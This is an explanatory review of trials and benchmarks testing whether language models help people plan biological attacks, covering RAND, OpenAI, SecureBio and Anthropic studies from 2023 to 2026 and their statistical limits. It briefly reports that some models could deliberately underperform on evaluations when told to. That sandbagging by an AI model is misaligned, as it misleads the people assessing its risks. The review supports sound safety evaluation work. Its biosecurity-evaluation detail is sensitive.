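A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A result that misses this threshold doesn't show that the true difference is zero, because the trial may have been too small to distinguish a real effect from chance.

The chance that a trial will detect a real effect is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. OpenAI had 25 people in each of its four groups. For two groups of 25, the smallest effect that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

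(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations.

The first number comes from the 5% threshold, the second comes from the 80% power, and the square root reflects the uncertainty in comparing two averages of 25 people each. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. An improvement of 0.8 standard deviations would be very large, because the average person using the model would do better than about 79% of the people without it. If the true effect were half as big, a trial of this size would miss it about seven times in ten, and detecting it reliably would take about 100 people per group.

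OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement. This lowers the smallest effect the trial could detect to about 0.7 standard deviations, before any further adjustment. The company acknowledged that its trial could find "only very large effect sizes".

RAND's main comparison, with four teams against eight, was weaker still. Mouton and colleagues reported that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability, but an observed gap of that size would only just have reached significance. Judging by the spread of the team scores, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. This is probably too low, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, which implies closer to twenty times as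 many.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty more usefully. RAND's team scores give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. A true improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the internet-only average from 3.5 to 4.3, past the score at which RAND's scale changes from "untenable" to "problematic". The trial is evidence against a dramatic improvement, such as one that would have made these plans workable, but not against a modest one.

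Neither trial could easily have been much larger, because experts are expensive, the work needs tight security, and every participant learns something about biological threats. OpenAI kept its trial small to limit how many people gained that knowledge, since it planned to repeat the trial and expected other developers to run their own.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that the choice of test determined whether it passed. The company had compared its groups on many measures and tasks, which made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

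Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but makes a trial more likely to miss real effects. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.1%, and a trial with 25 people per group could then reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or larger.

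OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only that measure, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and thought that OpenAI had, probably by accident, under-reported a result that people should regard as significant. He added that an experiment can fail to reject the idea that a model makes no difference but can never prove it, least of all with 25 people per group.

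Marcus has the stronger argument, with one reservation. The obvious question for the trial was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a single question needs only a single test. A correction for multiple comparisons makes sense when asking which of the five tasks the model helped with, because that means looking at several results and picking out the striking ones. But the single test on accuracy is fully convincing only if OpenAI had chosen accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, and its report presents five outcomes side by side. Choosing accuracy afterwards because it showed the largest gain would create the problem that the correction is meant to prevent.

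OpenAI's own discussion gives another reason to prefer the less strict test. The company wrote that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but that in testing for danger, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. The trial was meant to act as a tripwire, and a strict correction makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

Even a clearly statistically significant result would not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI tried to answer this by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it considered more worrying. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant. The company acknowledged that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

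### From the results to the headlines

Public accounts of the results mostly left out these qualifications. According to RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". RAND titled its announcement "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* treated OpenAI's trial similarly, describing GPT-4 in its subtitle as "no more risky than online search".

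Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's announcement may have overstated its result. RAND had studied whether people could produce a plan but announced a conclusion about the risk of an attack. He made the same complaint about OpenAI, which had studied access to information but described its finding as being about "biological threat creation". His criticism would also apply to a trial in which the model had helped.

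The full report was worded more carefully than the announcement. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They also suggested that the trial may have found no difference because the participants lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or because the study's design prevented anyone from writing a good plan. Either problem would have produced the same result even if the models were dangerous.

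Walsh also thought that both teams lost information by reducing long texts to scores. Two of RAND's plans might each have scored 3 for different reasons, and knowing which steps people failed at, with and without a model, could help decide what to protect. He also thought that a company paying for a trial of its own product has a conflict of interest, but that an independent institute may not get access to unreleased or modified models. OpenAI could give its experts a GPT-4 without refusals, while RAND's teams had to use models with the safeguards on.

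### The sceptical case at the end of 2024

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues from universities, research institutes and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral published the fullest scholarly statement of the sceptical case. They reviewed the published research and judged that access to information through current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

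Peppin and colleagues drew their evidence on language models mainly from four studies. One was the MIT class exercise, which they discounted because it had no internet-only group. The other three were RAND's trial, OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's brief account of tests on Claude 3, which reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to show whether it was statistically significant. They noticed that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in all three. These studies are therefore less independent than they look, because they all drew on the same firm's judgement about what to ask and how to grade the answers.

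The review is strongest on the stages that come after planning. The authors cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They argue that researchers should study how AI affects the whole chain of stages, instead of testing what a model knows about biology, and should pay more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology. The estimate of 30,000 is not entirely reassuring, because the group would grow considerably if models enabled even a small share of the world's other biology graduates to join it.

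The review is weaker where it treats the lack of a significant result as evidence of no effect. One caption states that all the studies with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk", but the table itself lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model. Two small trials and one unpublished one cannot rule out a moderate uplift. The review's conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable standard for the claim that chatbots will let amateurs start pandemics, but the claim that a knowledgeable chatbot improves someone's research a little is not extraordinary, and OpenAI's data weakly support it.

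### A finding about the models of 2023

RAND's researchers limited their conclusion to the models available in summer 2023. They wrote that planning a biological attack was beyond those models, but that they had not measured how far beyond. The task might be just out of reach, in which case the next generation of models could manage it, or it might be so complex that no language model ever will. OpenAI's trial is also limited to that period, since its students used the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

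In the two trials, the models with safeguards on gave teams of researchers no large advantage in planning over a search engine. Without safeguards, GPT-4 may have helped experts a little. These results refuted the strongest readings of the 2023 red-teaming, that chatbots were already giving people something they could not get elsewhere. They did not establish the general argument that a model trained on public text can never add anything to search, because that argument applies to every future model and the trials covered three at most.

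Peppin and colleagues still relied on these trials in December 2024, when the models tested were more than a year old. Researchers have since run similar trials with stronger models. RAND has also published a very different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this may create a false sense of security.

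## Benchmarks that compare models with working biologists

A planning trial takes months, so its results often describe models that developers have already replaced. Benchmarks are much quicker because once researchers have written the questions and recorded how people score on them, they can run the same test on every new model as often as they like. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' published tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

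By 2025 the best models were outscoring specialists on some of the hardest benchmarks. How much that matters depends on what the questions required, who the specialists were and how they took the test.

### From quiz questions to laboratory problems

Ho and Berg found that companies relied mostly on three public benchmarks. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. Its makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

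LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers a research assistant's tasks, such as interpreting figures and handling DNA sequences. For the ProtocolQA section, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

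The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, comes closer to laboratory work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, most of the test's developers came from the center and SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers looked for problems that matter in practice and could not be solved by a web search. They left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

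SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the organisation tries to measure one specific ability with each benchmark, then combines several benchmarks to cover a possible route to harm. A high VCT score is therefore mainly evidence of skill at virology troubleshooting. It doesn't show that a model could help someone obtain materials or organise a project.

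The test's makers say some of the questions cover tacit knowledge, but a written question can cover only the part of it that experts have put into words, such as what a certain kind of failure usually means.

### How the scoring works

VCT questions list several statements, and a person or model must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. Five statements that could each be true or false give 32 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one right answer.

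All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences in ability. Suppose every question had five statements and a person had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. A difference of 11 percentage points in accuracy on individual statements would therefore double the score.

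The scores aren't misleading, since one wrong belief can ruin an experiment, but a model that scores twice as high as the experts does not necessarily know twice as much. Ho and Berg also noticed that models scored lower on the VCT in this format than when they had to pick one right answer or write their own.

### Finding a fair human score

Experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) answered questions in their own specialities. Virology is a broad field, and a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. If a model had beaten experts on questions outside their specialities, that would have shown only that it had broader knowledge.

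*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three dozen experts averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The low score partly reflects the scoring rule and the difficulty of the questions, some of which are so specialised that experts struggle to agree on the answer. Such disagreement also weakens the test, because the answer key may record one expert's opinion.

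Most of these experts answered only some of the questions, which makes their individual scores unreliable. In SecureBio's 2026 tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model beat every expert but one on a different benchmark of rare biological knowledge, and that expert had answered just two questions. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right a quarter of the time. The average across all the experts is a better guide than the percentage of them a model beat.

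The UK government's AI Security Institute used a looser baseline. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes private tests of biology and chemistry with over 280 open-ended questions each. The institute compared models with people who had doctorates in relevant subjects or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know the risks of biology well without having worked in a laboratory recently, so beating this group is less impressive than beating virologists in their own fields.

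Even similar questions can produce very different human baselines. OpenAI tested its open-weight models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and reported an average human score of 40% in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), nearly twice the VCT average. All the models in that comparison scored above 40%. Human and model scores from the two tests are not interchangeable, and a trend is meaningful only if it comes from one test with one scoring rule.

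### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The institute has the longest series of results on one set of questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% below its experts on biology. A model first overtook the experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% above them. These percentages are relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the models' scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. On the subset about troubleshooting experiments, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and every leading model the institute tested in 2025 did too.

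Cai described OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, as matching the median expert on the VCT. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test, reported that it outscored 94% of the experts. Anthropic's Claude models went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year.

The table gives later scores on the same test. Ho and Berg reported the first two scores, and the third comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such results. The rest come from SecureBio's GPT-5.5 tests and *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

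| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| o3, 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 52% each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% |

The GPT-5.5 version outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, a result SecureBio had previously seen only with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ability was also no longer confined to a few companies. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third among 13 models, and DeepSeek releases its models with open weights.

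The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports even higher scores, 55% to 61% for the latest models in 2026, and puts those models level with teams of leading virologists. These scores are hard to reconcile with SecureBio's, and the article does not name the models or the version of the test. SecureBio scores the questions without images separately, which may explain the difference. SecureBio's figures are safer for tracking a trend because it now runs its benchmarks through a standard process to make scores for different models comparable.

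Two broader surveys from 2025 also found leading models near or above expert level on tests that included molecular biology, genetics and cloning. They were Lenni Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* and a RAND report by Dev and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. Ho and Berg combined data from both surveys with company reports. On most of the public multiple-choice tests they plotted, models were below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025.

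### Which improvements mattered

Over the same years, developers trained models to reason step by step before answering, enabled them to interpret images, and connected them to web search and other software. To find out how much each change contributed, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it, but most published scores compare whole models.

The institute tested models' use of images fairly directly, with questions in which a novice shows the model a laboratory photograph, such as one of a dish that may be contaminated, and asks for advice. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Until 2025 the models' advice was much worse than a doctoral student's, and in mid-2025 a model beat the experts for the first time. Models had therefore become able to use the pictures, which a beginner may find easier to provide than an accurate description,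 but these results don't show how much of the rise in VCT scores came from images.

Search and software tools help models with longer tasks. Models with these tools could find DNA sequences in online databases from general instructions. The institute suggested that such help might shorten some design work from weeks to days, but it was judging the whole process and had not measured the time saved.

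Tools seem less important for the VCT, whose writers tried to choose questions that a search would not answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting its models carry out multi-step tasks. A model with web access may also find a benchmark's answers online, so OpenAI blocked certain websites during its virology test and checked the browsing records for cheating.

The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is more circumstantial. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before it answers, and it did far better on the VCT. But o3 was also newer and differed in other ways. The institute thought it "likely" that better reasoning and better supporting software were reinforcing each other. Its clearest measurement of the software's effect came from programming, where the best software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, though the gain in biology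 may not be the same.

Cai also observed that biology scores were rising along with scores in other fields. This suggests much of the improvement came from models getting better in general rather than from special training in biology. If so, a developer can't expect to avoid these abilities just by not setting out to build a biology model.

### Where experts still did better

OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into short written-answer questions, which are harder than multiple choice. It gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus baseline was 54%. In August 2025, every model OpenAI compared, including o3, scored below both figures.

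GPT-5.3-Codex later scored 43.8%, slightly better than the median scientist but still ten points short of the consensus. The shortfall counts against the claim that models beat experts at troubleshooting in general. However, the consensus is a higher standard than the VCT's figure of 22.1%, which is an average of individuals working alone. A consensus is the right comparison for someone who could consult a team of scientists, but not for a would-be attacker working alone.

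Models also struggled to connect steps they could do separately. In the institute's tests, they could retrieve the pieces of DNA for a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to design the whole plasmid. A common mistake was putting the pieces in the wrong order. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in longer computer-based tasks but sometimes made simple programming mistakes.

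The institute's graders scored protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. Models began producing workable protocols for the tested tasks in late 2024, and researchers confirmed in a laboratory that selected ones could work. These laboratory tests are better evidence than a quiz score, although a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works for trained researchers.

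### When a test stops being useful

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, usually because they all score close to the maximum, which may be below 100%. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 90%.

Anthropic called the VCT saturated when it released Claude 4 because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and errors in the questions were very unlikely to account for the remaining 56%. Later scores showed they were right that the test could still measure progress. But Anthropic's use of "saturated" points to a different limit. After a model has outscored every expert, there are no higher human scores to help interpret further gains.

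Many older questions are saturated in the ordinary sense. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this for RAND with item response theory, a method also used to design school examinations. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a given a, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P). A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of getting right.

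Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. A flat average score does not necessarily mean that progress has stopped, because scores on a few difficult questions may be rising quickly while scores on hundreds of easy ones stay near their maximum.

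Harder tests can postpone saturation. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions about things only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. But test writers eventually run out of people who can write the questions and check the answers. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a researcher leaving the organization listed understanding models that exceed all human experts among the field's most pressing challenges.

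*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that training models to do well on a widely shared test can raise their scores without improving the underlying ability. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

### Why passing means less than failing

A low score on a good benchmark is reassuring because some abilities are necessary for giving useful help. If a model can't diagnose common problems in virology, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through them. Good performance, which Ho and Berg call "highly ambiguous", removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model could guide the beginner successfully.

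Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose experts think before a test that there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice dangerous help. A model that could do so would pass 95% of the time, and one that could not would pass 80% of the time, because answering questions is easier than guiding a project. If the model fails, that chance falls from 20% to about 6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 23%. A pass would be much stronger evidence if models that could not help novices rarely passed, but no benchmark has established that.

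Ho and Berg gave the VCT more weight than other benchmarks because it is difficult and focuses on practical virology. They still concluded that the published tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections in 2025, because the same tests could no longer rule out that possibility. These positions are consistent, since a company can have good reason to take precautions against a danger it is uncertain about.

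A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, so a low overall score would have been almost no evidence of what it knew. SecureBio also calculates scores that leave out refused questions, but these can mislead if the questions a model agrees to answer are easier than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had not detected any doing so during its normal tests.

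Each VCT item also tests only a single exchange, one question and one answer, as Cai acknowledged. The question writer has already decided which details matter, described them accurately and listed the possible explanations. In a real laboratory, a person must notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it to the model. If the first answer doesn't help, they have to decide what to ask next. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that doctoral researchers give.

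When Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to language models for the VCT, the novices averaged 28%, higher than the experts' average but lower than the models' own scores.

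## Human trials on screen with stronger models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers again compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. This time most trials found that the model helped, sometimes a great deal. All the work still took place on a screen. In Anthropic's trials, even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

### Novices on difficult questions

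Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through 206 written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task. The eight task sets included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice tasks to 13 hours for the longest.

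The ten non-scientists alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one condition. Everyone could search the web. In the model condition, participants could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude, and check one model's answers against another's.

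The researchers reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models.

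All-or-nothing scoring also makes the improvement look larger. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while guessing would earn about 3%. If every question had five independent statements, those scores would correspond to judging about 55% of the statements correctly without models and about 77% with them. That is still a substantial gain, and people with models also did better when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

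The researchers had an expert average for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat it on three. On a test about working with human pathogens, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology techniques, scoring 33% to the novices' 25%. However, the novices had far more time, with up to an hour and a half for a task from these tests, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for a question for the experts.

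Models gave no measurable help on the longest task, a virology design problem. People with models averaged 53% and people without them 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the most important scientific paper, which left less for a model to find, and had accidentally omitted part of the instructions. But this task came closest to a real project, so the exception deserves more weight than one of eight task sets normally would.

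Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers used a language model to classify what participants wrote, and it also found mentions of model refusals among 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no access to a model. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems, which gave little reason for refusal. Participants could also take a refused question to another company's model, as an attacker could.

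### Why models often did better alone

On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, about twice what novices scored with a model's help. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 61% and assisted novices scored 42%. This may seem odd, since the novices could have copied the models' answers.

By the same rough classification, 83% of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Checking does little good if a person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 50% of questions right and a novice alone gets 5%. If the novice replaces the model's answers with their own on 30% of questions, chosen more or less at random, the combined score is 36.5% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5%). Zhang and colleagues did find that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

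Part of the gap probably exists because the researchers could pick the best model after seeing the scores, while the novices had to choose among models without knowing which was best. On the test about human pathogens, assisted novices did about as well as the average model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people improve on the model's work when problems are less structured. But a few participants had found the full exam questions online, which makes the result hard to interpret.

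Deferring to a model helps only when the model is right. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a case where the model was wrong. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who had worked on the university's 2023 exercises, knew that scientists were about to publish a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The report warned that releasing them could be catastrophic. Before it came out, he gave 12 biologists with graduate training an hour to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria.

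Ten of the biologists used the web and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and averaged 28.5 out of 100. The two who had only the web averaged 43.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and a comparison group of two is too small to establish much. Copies of a language model did the grading. A 2010 magazine article graded the same way scored 36, so both groups did about as well as someone who had copied that article.

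Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, and its summary scored 80. He tried not to give away the answer but could not be certain that he had avoided giving hints. He kept asking the model for examples and asking it to reconsider, whereas the biologists mostly accepted its first answers, including a false claim that the bacteria could not grow. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 even when he questioned it. The gap between 28.5 and 80 suggests that the answers people get from a model depend heavily on how they question it, and that even trained biologists may not know what to ask about a threat they have never heard of.

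### Anthropic's planning trials

Planning a project is much harder than answering set questions. In a trial reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, with 8 to 10 people in each group. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use a version of Claude that had a research tool and no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

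| Group | Average score | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic did not state what the margins represent, which matters with groups this small. The Opus 4 result is very unlikely to be due to chance if they are standard deviations or 95% confidence intervals, but it is borderline if they are standard errors. The smaller gain with Sonnet 4 is clearly significant only if the margins are standard deviations.

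Despite the higher scores, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough on its own to make the plan unlikely to work. Anthropic later reported that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the internet-only group.

Before looking at the results, Anthropic chose an uplift ratio of 5 as the threshold for significant additional risk and considered anything up to 2.8 acceptable. But the internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the model group would have produced a ratio of only 4, and the upper threshold could not be reached. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this meant a gain in the average score, it could not be reached either, since the largest possible gain was 0.75. The actual ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic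 judged it too close to 2.8 to dismiss, and the result contributed to its decision to tighten safeguards.

Anthropic presented these results as an important update to RAND's 2023 trial, which it described as similar in design. Both had expert graders and an internet-only group, but RAND's teams of three worked for seven weeks rather than two days and used models that often refused to answer. RAND's graders judged whether a plan would work overall, while Deloitte awarded marks for individual steps. A plan can earn many marks and still fail, so Deloitte's method was better suited to detecting partial improvements.

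Few other companies were publishing trials like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024, so the comparison evidently covered only recent models.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic next tested whether its models could help people with PhD-level expertise in biology. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, it asked participants to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and listed 18 possible critical failures. Ten participants used the model and 11 had only the internet.

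The biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1, compared with 0.498 for those with Opus 4 in an earlier trial. Much of this apparent progress came from the longer time limit, which was four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The internet-only group also did better with more time. The uplift over each trial's internet-only group was similar, at 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

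Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. Opus 4.5's uplift was 1.97, just below the first threshold, and its average of 5.8 critical failures was clearly above the second. The uplift figure implies that the internet-only group averaged about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.333, the uplift would have exceeded 2. A trial with 21 people cannot distinguish between those averages, so a result just below 2 should be read much like one just above it.

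Anthropic ran a similar protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The participants, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours of working time. Six of them could use only the internet. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, with access to a wider range of software tools.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
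| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but none of their protocols was complete. The best had two critical failures, as did the best protocol from someone using Opus 4.6. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, either because they had three days instead of four or because averages from ten people vary a lot by chance. The model's own protocols were at least as good as the typical assisted biologist's, similar to what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

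As the average number of critical failures falls, the chance of a protocol with none may rise slowly at first and then much faster. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, that chance would be about 0.1% at an average of 5.6 failures, 0.7% at 4.3 and 15% at 1.8. Real mistakes are not independent, because a careful biologist avoids many of them at once, but the rise could still be fairly sudden. Someone with a complete protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic described as difficult for experts.

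A separate trial dealt with plans for a catastrophic biological agent rather than a known protocol. Ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours. Outside experts judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and found technical gaps even in the best ones. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The graders saw no clear advance on earlier models. Anthropic described no internet-only group, so the trial is evidence about the quality of the plans but not about uplift.

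### Who grades and who sets the marks

Anthropic's trials are the most direct evidence on planning, but Anthropic built the model, paid for the trials, set the thresholds and decided what the results meant. For Opus 4.5, it planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign. Mythos Preview's average was 4.3, which would have met that threshold. By then, however, Anthropic was using a stricter threshold of 1.8, because it said the protocol was for a known virus and already published. It had described the earlier thresholds as highly conservative and warned that it might change them. Its reason is sensible, but the virus was already just as well known when Anthropic set the first threshold.

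This does not mean that Anthropic systematically plays down its results. It adopted costlier protections partly because of the Opus 4 trial, and it published the figures that show the mark changed. In June 2026, Anthropic called its risk judgement on Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgements on previous models. Small trials matter more when the judgement is close. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges the company to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

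Neither Anthropic nor Zhang and colleagues could hide from participants whether they had a model. People who expect a model to help may work harder with it, and people without one may give up sooner. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the participants on the written tasks by the hour, with no bonuses for good scores. This reduced the incentive to cheat, but it also gave participants who had only the internet little reason to keep working on a question that seemed hopeless.

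Researchers can at least hide from graders which group each participant was in, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) did when its plans were graded. In describing its trials, Anthropic doesn't mention whether it did the same. Graders might recognise a model's writing anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' study, responses averaged 92 words from people with models and 41 from people without them.

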